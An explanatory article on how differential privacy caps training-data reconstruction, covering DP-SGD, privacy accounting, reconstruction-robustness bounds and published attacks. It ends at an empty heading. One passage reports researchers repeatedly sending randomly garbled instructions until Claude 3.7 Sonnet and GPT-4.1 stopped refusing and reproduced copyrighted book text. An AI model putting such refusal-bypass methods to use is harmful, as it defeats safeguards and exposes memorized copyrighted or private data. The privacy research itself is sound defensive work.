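# Limits on reconstructing training data from models trained with differential privacy

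## What training-data reconstruction is and what differential privacy promises

Training-data reconstruction is the recovery of a training example, exact or approximate, from a machine learning model or from the updates computed while training it. The example may be a photograph, a medical record or a paragraph of an email. Differential privacy (DP) is the main mathematical defence. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if changing one record in its data changes the probability of any output only within a stated limit. A number called the privacy budget sets this limit, and a larger budget means weaker protection. Developers achieve DP by adding random noise of a chosen size. A growing set of theorems uses the privacy budget to cap how well anyone could reconstruct a training example, whatever their method or computing power.

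### Three kinds of attack

A clinic that treats only HIV patients might train a model on their records. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a patient's record tries to learn whether the clinic trained on it. Here, confirming that it did would disclose the patient's diagnosis. In attribute inference, an attacker who knows the patient's age and postcode tries to learn one missing field, such as viral load. Reconstruction means obtaining the content of the record itself, such as a chest scan, without already having it.

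*SoK* (2025), a survey of reconstruction attacks, describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. An attacker who could infer membership perfectly, and who had a list of candidates certain to contain the target, could reconstruct the target by testing every candidate. This would work for a four-digit code but not for a photograph, because the list of possible photographs would be too long to test.

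The difference between inferring membership and reconstructing a record affects how much noise a developer needs. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) points out that membership is a single bit of information about a record, so a defence that hides it also hides anything larger, such as the record's contents. But a model can reveal whose records were in the training data and still reveal little of what those records contained. Sometimes that is acceptable. In the paper's example of a social network, participation is usually public, but private photos and messages need protecting. A developer who is only worried about reconstruction may be able to add less noise, which would make the model more accurate.

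Attribute inference can succeed even against someone whose record was never in the training data. A model may reflect the fact that most patients with certain symptoms have a certain condition, which lets an attacker guess the condition of anyone with those symptoms. *Synthetic Data* (2022), an overview of artificially generated datasets, reports that many privacy researchers no longer count attribute inference as a violation for reasons like this. It also notes a milder version of the problem for reconstruction, since even an algorithm that generates records at random will match some real ones. An attacker's success is therefore meaningful only when compared with what the attacker could have achieved without the target's record in the training data.

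### Why trained models leak

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the training text, and for some passages the weights end up encoding the passage itself, which researchers call memorization. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems for it in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more if the reply was close enough to the real text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. They then obtained 95.8% of the book from Claude and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

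Unlike in those striking cases, most of the experiments, which covered eleven in-copyright books, yielded 10% of the text or less. Famous novels are also easy targets because the web has many copies and quotations of them, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that duplication makes memorization more likely. A letter that occurs once in the training data is harder to extract than a bestseller.

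A verbatim match doesn't prove memorization by itself, since a model can sometimes produce a predictable sentence that wasn't in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring how likely the model is to generate comparable text from outside the training data, and counting a match as extraction only if its probability exceeds a threshold based on that measurement.

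### The attack that made noise unavoidable

Concern that published results can reveal private records predates today's large-scale machine learning. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database with one secret bit for each of n people. An attacker can ask for approximate counts, such as how many people in a given group have their bit set to 1. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument that these counts can reveal most of the bits. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, and every answer is accurate to within 5% of n. The attacker then picks any list of bits consistent with all the answers. If that list were wrong about more than 20% of people, more than 10% of people would have the same error (1 instead of 0, or 0 instead of 1). The true and guessed counts for that group would then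 differ by more than 10% of n. But both counts are within 5% of n of the published answer, so they can differ by at most 10% of n. The guess is therefore right about at least 80% of people. This version needs 2ⁿ questions. A second version needs only on the order of n random questions and a linear program, provided the errors are well below √n.

An attacker can rebuild a database from overly accurate answers to too many questions, so anyone who publishes many statistics has to accept some noise. This discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy (DP) in 2006. Dinur and Nissim's result identifies an amount of noise that is too little to prevent reconstruction, while the theorems on reconstruction under DP give an amount that suffices.

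Blocking this particular attack is a weak standard for privacy, however. Suppose the publisher answers every question from a random half of the database. No attacker can then recover 75% of the bits, because half of them are missing, but the answers may expose everyone in the half that was used. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy". DP avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to each record separately.

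### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, here the whole training procedure, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. The datasets are fixed, so the inequality holds regardless of what an attacker knows or where the data came from. S can be any set of outputs, such as all the models from which a certain attack recovers Alice's scan.

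Leaving δ aside, one record can multiply the probability of such an event by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. δ is a small additional amount by which the probability may exceed this limit. It has to be very small because an algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would publish ten of them on average. Hayes and colleagues therefore want δ to be no larger than one divided by the number of records.

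The definition can also be read as a limit on how well a statistical test can tell from the finished model whether Alice's record was in the data. If an attacker's test has a false-alarm rate of a, its chance of correctly detecting her record is at most e^ε·a + δ. With ε = 1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, this limit is about 2.7% when δ is negligible. With ε = 8, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so it provides no useful limit at that false-alarm rate.

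"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Under the add-or-remove convention, D′ has one record more or one fewer than D. Under replace-one, the datasets have the same size and one record is swapped for another. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so the same algorithm can have a noticeably larger budget under replace-one. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating both the convention and the unit of privacy with every guarantee. The unit of privacy is whatever counts as one record, such as a text sequence, a document, or everything from one user.

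Two consequences of the definition do most of the work in what follows:

- **Post-processing.** Anything computed from the output of a DP algorithm, without going back to the data, has the same guarantee as the output. A reconstruction attack is a computation of just this kind.
- **Composition.** Several DP computations on the same data are together still DP, with a larger budget. In the simplest form the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. This remains true when each computation depends on the results of the previous ones, as the steps of training do.

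### One step of DP-SGD

The standard method for training neural networks with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each training example, ordinary gradient descent computes a gradient, a vector that shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD limits the size of each gradient and then adds random noise to mask each example's contribution.

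1. **Sample.** Draw a batch by including each training example independently with probability q. With q = 1 every example takes part, which is the full-batch case.
2. **Clip.** Compute each example's gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed clipping norm C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
3. **Sum.** Add up the clipped gradients.
4. **Add noise.** Add to every coordinate of the sum an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC.

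The optimiser then updates the weights with the noisy sum. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping norm.

Clipping makes the guarantee possible, because without it a single unusual example could have a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to mask. After clipping, adding or removing one example moves the sum of the gradients by at most C. Replacing one example can move it by up to 2C, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions.

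The usual privacy analysis assumes that the attacker sees all the noisy sums. The final weights are computed from those sums, so by post-processing the guarantee covers them too. Hayes and colleagues mention special settings in which researchers have proved a stronger guarantee when the attacker sees only the final model.

### Gaussian noise and the other versions of DP

A single (ε, δ) pair describes Gaussian noise poorly, because each Gaussian mechanism satisfies the definition for a whole curve of pairs. Composing many steps using only one of those pairs loses precision. Researchers have devised several alternatives, all of which are easiest to understand through the Gaussian mechanism.

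Suppose an algorithm publishes a vector after adding normal noise of standard deviation s to each coordinate, and one record can move the vector by a distance of at most Δ. On neighbouring datasets, the outputs then follow normal distributions that differ only in their centres, which are at most Δ apart. An attacker's ability to tell the datasets apart depends on this distance measured in standard deviations, which is at most μ = Δ/s. The task is no easier than deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 or from one with mean μ and variance 1.

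That comparison is the definition of μ-Gaussian DP, or μ-GDP, which Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, introduced. An algorithm is μ-GDP if distinguishing any two neighbouring datasets from its output is at least as hard as distinguishing those two normal distributions. At a false-alarm rate of a, the lowest miss rate that any test between the two distributions can reach is

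G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. G_μ is one example of a trade-off function. The authors also allow other curves f in its place, and call the general notion f-DP: at every false-alarm rate a, no test can have a miss rate below f(a). As a guide to the scale, they regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%. All of this concerns membership, and a value of μ that is poor by that standard can still leave a detailed record hard to reconstruct.

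Rényi DP and zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) measure the gap between the two output distributions with an average instead of a test. For output distributions P and Q, the Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where P/Q is the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same output, and E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. Raising α puts more weight on the rare outputs that give the most away. Rényi DP bounds this divergence at a chosen order. For Gaussian noise the divergence is at most αΔ²/(2s²), a straight line in α, and Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, turned the line into a definition: an algorithm is ρ-zCDP if D_α is at most ρα for every α above 1 and every pair of neighbours. The Gaussian mechanism therefore has ρ = Δ²/(2s²), which is μ²/2.

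Composition is simple in both systems. The ρ values of successive steps add up, and the μ values combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. One full-batch step of DP-SGD has μ = 1/σ under the add-or-remove convention, so T such steps have

μ = √T/σ and ρ = μ²/2 = T/(2σ²).

Pillutla and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise, the guarantee is the same as if all the intermediate weights had been fixed in advance, even though later gradients depend on earlier noisy results. Under replace-one, with the same σ, μ doubles and ρ quadruples. When q is below 1, the formulas do not apply directly, and developers use numerical software to calculate the smaller budget that random sampling allows.

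Published results come in all these currencies, so conversions are unavoidable.

| Starting guarantee | What it implies |
|---|---|
| ε-DP with δ = 0 | ρ-zCDP with ρ = ε²/2 |
| μ-GDP | ρ-zCDP with ρ = μ²/2 |
| ρ-zCDP | (ε, δ)-DP for any δ > 0, with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) |
| μ-GDP | (ε, δ)-DP for any ε ≥ 0, with δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) |
| ρ-zCDP | μ-GDP for some μ between √(πρ) and √(8ρ), depending on ρ |

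The last row comes from *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026), which gives the smallest μ for which every ρ-zCDP algorithm is μ-GDP. For ρ = 1, this μ is about 1.86. Solving ρ = μ²/2 for μ gives √(2ρ), or about 1.41, which is correct for the Gaussian mechanism but not for ρ-zCDP algorithms in general.

The choice of privacy measure can matter a lot. For 100 full-batch steps with σ = 6.9, μ is about 1.45 and ρ about 1.05. This ρ implies (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP, a conversion that *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) uses as a reference point. The exact formula for μ-GDP gives a somewhat smaller ε of about 6.8 at the same δ. Knowing only that ε = 8 gives no useful limit on a membership test with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the trade-off curve for μ = 1.45 shows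 that such a test detects the record at most 19% of the time. Both describe the same training run, but (8, 10⁻⁵) leaves out most of what is known about it. If the neighbours are replace-one, ρ rises to 4.2 and the same zCDP conversion gives an ε of about 18.

### What "impossible" means here

Papers in this field often call their results impossibility theorems. Each theorem limits every possible attack, because an attack is post-processing and so can be any function of the model, however long it takes to compute. Unlike most encryption, DP doesn't depend on some problem being hard for computers, so neither faster hardware nor a better algorithm can break the guarantee. The standard setting also assumes a strong attacker, called an informed adversary, who knows every training record except the target.

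Experiments cannot provide this kind of assurance. Hayes and colleagues compared an existing attack that uses the finished model with a new one that uses the noisy gradients. At large privacy budgets, the new attack was orders of magnitude more accurate, so estimates based on the older attack would have greatly understated the risk.

Some theorems, known as reconstruction robustness (ReRo) results, cap the probability that any attack comes within a given distance of the target. Others give a lower bound on the average error. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, for example, prove one for the mean squared error of any attempt to reconstruct a data point from the output of any ρ-zCDP algorithm. The risk is never zero, because an attacker can guess without seeing the model. A random guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, however much noise is added in training. If a theorem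 caps the chance of success at 2%, no attack does better under its assumptions, but a cap of 95% may mean either that a strong attack exists or that the bound is too loose to rule one out.

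## Specifying the attacker, the target and what counts as success

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on photographs of cars and wants to promise that nobody can recover a licence plate from it. To quantify that promise with a theorem, the company must first specify what the attacker knows about the other photographs, what the attacker believes about the plate beforehand, and what the company will release. It must also choose how to measure the error in a guess and how small an error counts as success. Two analysts who make these choices differently can correctly derive very different limits for the same model.

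### What the attacker knows

Most work on this subject assumes the attacker that Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, defined. Their informed adversary wants to recover a single training record, the target z, and has access to:

- every other training record, a set written D₋
- the released model θ
- the training algorithm, including settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps
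- optionally, some side knowledge about the target.

Few real attackers know this much. Balle and colleagues chose such a strong attacker because a defence that works against it should also work against weaker ones, and because the definition of DP already compares datasets that are identical except for one record. They assume the attacker knows the training algorithm because security engineers generally consider it bad practice to rely on a secret method. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues point out in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) that assuming such a strong attacker also covers one who has planted records in the training data. The only thing the attacker must not know is the random noise, because they could then subtract it.

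Without noise, knowing the other records can be enough to recover the target exactly. One example is logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. When training has reached the optimum, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, apart from a regularisation term that the attacker can calculate. The attacker calculates the gradients of the known records, and the target's gradient must be whatever brings the total to zero. That gradient is the target's features multiplied by a single unknown number. Models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for every record, so the gradient's entry for that feature is the unknown number itself. Dividing the gradient by it gives the target's features. Balle and colleagues prove that this attack works whether or not the model has overfitted its data.

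### What the developer releases

A company that offers predictions through a website releases only the model's outputs, while a company that publishes its model releases the final weights. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by exchanging updates, a participant may also see intermediate versions of the model.

The usual guarantee for DP-SGD covers all of these cases, since it allows for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that normally only the final model is visible, but that researchers don't in general know how to prove a guarantee for that case alone. So a developer who keeps the gradients secret generally can't claim a better guarantee than the calculated one, though the actual privacy may be better.

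Releasing only the final model may give more privacy than releasing every training step, but this isn't guaranteed. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, for which it gives no more privacy. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) reaches the same result for an attacker who can insert a crafted gradient at every step. When the attacker can insert one only at some steps, the measured leakage reaches the theoretical limit only with an adversarially chosen loss and a large enough batch, which suggests that better guarantees are possible in some cases. Until someone proves a better guarantee that fits the model, the developer should calculate the limit as if the gradients were public.

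### Measuring the error

An error function ℓ compares the true record with the attacker's guess and returns a smaller number for a better guess. The attack counts as successful if the error is at most a threshold η. For a licence plate, ℓ could be 0 if the whole guess is correct and 1 otherwise, with any η below 1. For a photograph, a common choice is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels.

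The average pixel error can be large even when a reconstruction violates someone's privacy, for example when an attacker recovers a legible licence plate in front of a badly blurred street. Balle and colleagues also compared the labels that an accurate classifier gave to the original and to the reconstruction. A small pixel error implied similar labels, but so did some reconstructions with a larger error. Hayes and colleagues tried measuring success by the fraction of pixel values close to the original. People could easily see that the reconstruction resembled the target even when 40% of the values could be anything.

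Balle and colleagues therefore treat the choice of ℓ and η as a policy question, since the two should capture the least leakage that would seriously harm the person concerned. Attribute inference fits the same scheme, with an error function that checks only one field of the record, such as a diagnosis. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) argues that thresholds suit secrets that do harm only when an attacker recovers them almost exactly, while the expected error is a better measure for images, where even a partial reconstruction can be harmful.

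### Reconstruction robustness

With these choices made, Balle and colleagues define the guarantee itself. A training algorithm M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust, or (η, γ)-ReRo, with respect to a prior π and an error function ℓ if, for every set D₋ of other records and every attack R,

Pr[ℓ(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ, where Z ∼ π and θ ∼ M(D₋ ∪ {Z}).

The prior π is a probability distribution that describes what the attacker believes about the target before seeing the model. The target Z is drawn at random from π. The developer adds Z to the other records and runs the training algorithm, which produces θ. The attack R is any function that turns θ into a guess R(θ), and it succeeds if the guess's error is at most η. The definition requires the probability of success to be at most γ. Good protection means a small γ at an η large enough to include every guess that would do harm.

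The limit covers attackers who know D₋ and π, even though the formula doesn't explicitly give them either one, because it must hold for every function R once D₋ and π are fixed, including functions tailored to them. Making random choices can't improve on the best deterministic attack, which, given θ, picks the guess most likely to be within η of the target. Hayes and colleagues apply the same definition with θ as the full list of noisy gradients instead of the final model.

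The probability is an average over possible targets as well as over the noise, so a γ of 1% doesn't mean that every individual's risk is at most 1%. If one unusual type of record makes up 1% of the prior, an attack that always recovers records of that type and never recovers any others also has a success rate of 1%. A guarantee for that type of record requires a prior that contains only records of that type.

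### The baseline: guessing without the model

The baseline success κ is the chance that the best guess made without seeing the model is acceptable:

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η], where Z ∼ π.

Each possible guess z₀ would count as a success for some set of targets, and κ is the largest total prior probability of any such set. If only an exact match counts, κ is the probability of the most likely record.

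| What the attacker believes | What counts as success | κ |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten images, all equally likely | The right image | 0.1 |
| A four-digit licence plate, all numbers equally likely | All four digits | 10⁻⁴ |
| The same plate | At least three digits right | 0.0037 |
| A random nine-digit number | All nine digits | 10⁻⁹ |
| A 28 × 28 greyscale image, all pixel values equally likely | Every pixel within about an eighth of the full range | about 10⁻⁴⁷² |

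The third row shows the effect of the threshold. A guess such as 1234 now succeeds if the plate is 1234 or one of the 36 plates that differ from it in one digit, so a blind guess is 37 times as likely to succeed.

Hayes and colleagues use the ten-image shortlist in most of their experiments. It represents an attacker who has already narrowed down the possibilities. The list can be shortened to two candidates, which makes the task essentially membership inference, or lengthened to 10,000, as in the licence plate example. The figure in the last row, also from their work, is for an attacker who doesn't even know that images tend to contain shapes. Real attackers know a good deal about what images look like, and Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) found in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* that such knowledge strongly affects how much an attacker can recover under DP-SGD.

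When a formula for the prior isn't available, it may be possible to estimate κ from N records drawn from the prior. The estimate, κ̂, is the largest share of those records for which any single guess would be acceptable. Hayes and colleagues prove that, for any margin τ between 0 and 1, the true κ is at most κ̂/(1 − τ) with probability at least 1 − e^(−Nτ²κ/2). To be 95% sure that κ is at most twice the estimate (τ = ½), this bound requires about 240,000 samples if κ is 10⁻⁴ and about 24 billion if it is 10⁻⁹. Sampling is therefore practical for fairly guessable targets, but for a long random secret it's better to work out κ from the way the secret was generated.

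An 11% success rate is barely better than guessing from a shortlist of ten images, but it would be a serious privacy failure for a four-digit plate, which a random guess gets right only 0.01% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues therefore also report the advantage, here the success rate minus κ, the success rate of guessing without the model. The theorems that derive ReRo from DP also depend on κ, using it and the privacy budget to calculate γ, the bound on the attacker's success rate.

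κ can be misread because it depends only on the single best guess, which may have little to do with a particular victim. If 1% of users choose the password "123456", κ is at least 1%, even for an attacker who is after somebody's random twelve-character password. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises ReRo for this reason and calculates the baseline for a specific attempted attack instead.

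κ also concerns one designated target. An attacker who would be happy with any of the N training records has an easier job, as Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, explain. If a fixed guess has a 1% chance of being close enough to a random record, it has a 99.3% chance of being close enough to at least one of 500. The attacker would appear to succeed nearly every time without looking at the model. Maciazek and Allison's remedy is to check how often the same reconstruction matches a fresh dataset on which nobody trained the model, and to report this false-positive rate alongside the success rate.

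### Attackers who know less

A limit that holds for the informed adversary should also hold for an attacker who has never seen the other records, D₋, since the informed adversary could always ignore them. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this argument to extend a reconstruction bound to attackers who see only the output. Any attack that uses only the output can be treated as an informed attack that ignores D₋. Its success rate is at most γ for each possible D₋, and therefore at most γ on average over all of them.

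The averaging step assumes that the prior π still describes the target once D₋ is fixed, because the limit for each D₋ uses π. This is true if the records are independent, meaning that the other records carry no information about the target. It fails if the training data contain two photographs of the same car. An informed adversary who is after one photograph already has the other and can read the plate from it, so κ is 1 and a limit on reconstructing the plate offers no protection. An attacker with neither photograph starts with κ = 10⁻⁴, but the plate has influenced the model through two records, while the privacy budget limits the influence of one. Combining the small κ with the one-record budget would therefore understate the risk.

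Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, calculate how much correlations between records increase the risk. They bound how far a DP output can shift the odds an attacker assigns to one value of a person's data over another. If records are independent, an ε-DP output multiplies these odds by at most e^ε. If the database also contains an identical twin whose record always matches, the limit is e^(2ε), and with n identical records it is e^(nε). For ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one record, 7.4 for two and 22,000 for ten. Weaker correlations raise the limit less. If the combined influence of the other records on any one record, as the paper measures it, is at most one half, the limit is e^(4ε) however many records there are.

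Researchers have argued about whether this means that DP "assumes" independent data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) reports that Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, rejected that claim. He is right about the definition, which holds for any pair of neighbouring datasets wherever they came from. Independence matters only when someone uses the definition to bound what a less informed attacker can learn about a person. If the records aren't independent, the safest approach is to calculate κ from the uncertainty about the target that would remain after seeing all the other records, or to count related records as a single unit of privacy.

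### What attacks have managed so far

Balle and colleagues also built an attack on neural networks, for which no exact formula like the one for logistic regression is available. Their attacker trains thousands of imitation models, known as shadow models, each on D₋ plus a different substitute for the target. The attacker then trains another neural network, the reconstructor, to predict the substitute image from a shadow model's weights. When given the real model's weights, the reconstructor outputs a guess at the target.

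The researchers tested this on 1,000 targets from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their baseline was the image closest to the target among those the attacker already had. A reconstruction with a lower error than this baseline must contain something the attacker learned from the model.

| Average MSE without DP | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
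|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack using the final weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack without knowing the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack clearly succeeded in the standard setting, and hiding the weights behind a prediction service didn't stop it. But these 2022 results are a proof of concept on tiny models. The CIFAR-10 classifier had about 55,000 parameters and was right only about 40% of the time, so the results are weak evidence about the risk to large modern models.

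The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the model's random initial weights, even with 500 shadow models trained for each substitute image, or five million in all. Balle and colleagues suggested that reconstruction might be impossible in this setting, since even membership inference looked difficult. The attack also failed against models trained with DP, even at values of ε large enough that accuracy barely fell. At small ε, the reconstructor still produced realistic digits, but the wrong ones, so a realistic image isn't evidence that an attack has worked.

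The DP results may mean that DP prevents reconstruction even with a very large privacy budget, or, as Balle and colleagues acknowledged, that their attack handled noise poorly. The following year, Hayes and colleagues published a more accurate attack that uses the noisy gradients instead. At each of 100 full-batch steps, their attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records, which leaves the target's clipped gradient plus noise. The attacker then searches for an image whose gradients match these remainders across all the steps.

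This attack began to work well at an ε between 10² and 10³ on MNIST and between 10³ and 10⁴ on CIFAR-10, whereas the attack on the final model failed at every reasonable privacy setting. The gradient attack did better even though it used almost no prior knowledge about images and the other attack had learned from thousands of examples. These values of ε are far too large to protect against membership inference, but they are only the levels at which this particular attack starts to succeed. When the researchers gave the attacker a shortlist of candidates to compare with the gradients, the success rate improved by about an order of magnitude.

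Knowledge of the other records also affected the attack's success. In a related experiment with a shortlist, Hayes and colleagues stopped the attacker from subtracting the known gradients of those records. The attack got somewhat worse with four other records in the training set and did no better than chance with 128. A developer who had tested only this weaker attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

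Attacks without the initial weights don't always fail, either. Maciazek and Allison built a reconstructor that needs only the distribution the training data came from, not the initial weights or any of the other training records. They attacked classifiers made by taking a large pre-trained network and training new final layers on a small dataset. With ten MNIST training images, the attack recovered a recognisable training image 43% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%. With forty images, this fell to about 5%. DP-SGD could stop the attack, but only with enough noise to reduce accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. Their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because their training sets were much smaller, but it shows that an attack's failure in one setting is weak evidence that attacks will fail in another.

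The same caution applies to membership tests, which developers often use to check a DP model in practice. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious-looking examples during training. A wide range of existing tests then detected less leakage, in some cases almost none, although the proven privacy budget did not change. Either the filtered models leak less than the proven budget allows, or the tests are missing some of the leakage, and the authors say they can't tell which. Until someone can, a reconstruction bound for such a model has to use the proven budget.

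## Bounding the chance of reconstruction from the privacy budget

A developer who knows the baseline success κ and the privacy budget can already cap the chance of reconstruction. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, no attack succeeds with probability above

γ = κe^ε + δ.

For a four-digit licence plate, κ is 10⁻⁴, so training with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ keeps the attacker's chance of reconstructing it below about 0.03%. The proof uses only the definition of DP, comparing the real attack with the same attack on a model trained without the target's record.

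### The basic bound

We fix the other training records D₋, the prior π and an attack R. We then pick a substitute record z₀, such as a blank image, without looking at the target.

1. For each possible target z, let S_z be the set of models from which the attack would recover z to within the error η. The attack on z succeeds exactly when training produces a model in S_z.
2. The datasets D₋ ∪ {z} and D₋ ∪ {z₀} differ in one record, so the definition of DP gives Pr[M(D₋ ∪ {z}) ∈ S_z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₋ ∪ {z₀}) ∈ S_z] + δ.
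3. This inequality holds for every z, so it also holds on average when the target Z comes from the prior. The left side becomes the attacker's success rate. The right side becomes e^ε times the success rate of the same attack on a model trained with z₀ in place of Z, plus δ.
4. A model trained on z₀ carries no information about Z. Any guess the attacker extracts from it is a blind guess, which succeeds with probability at most κ.

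The success rate is therefore at most κe^ε + δ. Under the add-or-remove convention, the proof compares D₋ ∪ {z} with D₋ alone and is otherwise the same. Balle and colleagues derived the bound for δ = 0. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) stated it with the δ term.

The same swap can also be applied to the attacker's failures. A blind guess fails with probability at least 1 − κ, and DP limits how much more often a blind guess can fail than the real attack. Rearranging gives a success rate of at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ − δ). This bound is usually weaker than κe^ε + δ when κ is small, but it stays below 100% however large ε becomes, if κ + δ < 1.

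Kulynych and colleagues combine the two results into one limit on the attacker's success rate, 1 − f(κ), where f is the trade-off function of the training algorithm. The limit comes from treating the attack as a membership test that raises an alarm whenever the attack would recover Alice's scan from the model. If her scan wasn't in the data, any alarm is a false one caused by a lucky guess. Averaged over possible targets, the false-alarm rate is at most κ, so the attacker's success rate can't exceed the best detection rate at that false-alarm rate, which is 1 − f(κ). The formula works with any trade-off function, including the exact curve for the noise a developer used, which gives tighter limits than a single (ε, δ) pair.

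### A tighter bound from the odds

With two equally likely candidates and ε = 1, the basic bound is 136%, so it doesn't limit the chance of reconstruction. Under pure DP with the replace-one convention, Bayes' rule gives a tighter bound. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose training has produced a model θ and the attacker has made a guess. The guess is acceptable for some possible targets, which have a total prior probability of p, and unacceptable for the rest. By Bayes' rule, seeing θ multiplies the odds that the guess is acceptable by a ratio. The numerator is the average probability of producing θ from a target in the acceptable group, and the denominator is the average for the other group. Replacing a target in one group with a target in the other changes one record, so it changes the probability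 of θ by a factor of at most e^ε. The two averages can't differ by more than that either. Hence

posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

Since p is at most κ, converting the odds back to a probability gives

γ = κe^ε / (1 − κ + κe^ε).

The denominator is greater than 1 whenever ε is positive, so this odds bound is below κe^ε. The difference is negligible when κe^ε is small but becomes large as κe^ε approaches or passes 1. For two equally likely candidates and ε = 1, the odds bound limits the chance of reconstruction to 73%.

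Nobody can improve the odds bound without knowing more about the algorithm. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, which proves this version, shows that randomised response reaches it exactly. In randomised response, a person with one of ten possible values reports the true value with a certain probability and otherwise reports one of the other nine at random. To satisfy DP with ε = 1, the chance of a true report can be at most e/(e + 9), or 23.2%. An attacker who initially considers all ten values equally likely does best by believing the report, and is right 23.2% of the time, which equals the odds bound for κ = 0.1 and ε = 1. Randomised response also reaches the bound for uneven priors, provided no value is more than e^ε times as likely as another.

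When δ is positive, the same paper's bound for one target becomes γ + (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the odds bound. This is the attacker's chance of success if the algorithm publishes the record with probability δ and otherwise leaks as much as pure DP allows.

The odds bound uses a replace-one ε, so a developer with an add-or-remove budget has to double ε before using the formula. For two equally likely candidates and an add-or-remove ε of 1, the odds bound then limits the chance of reconstruction to 88%, while the failure bound, which needs no doubling, limits it to 82%. The developer can calculate all the bounds that apply and use the smallest.

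Odds also make it easier to discuss how much risk is acceptable. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (2026) suggests that a statistical agency perhaps shouldn't let a release raise an adversary's odds by a factor of more than two or three if the adversary had no prior reason to suspect anything. In the odds bound, a factor of three corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

### Bounds from Rényi DP and zCDP

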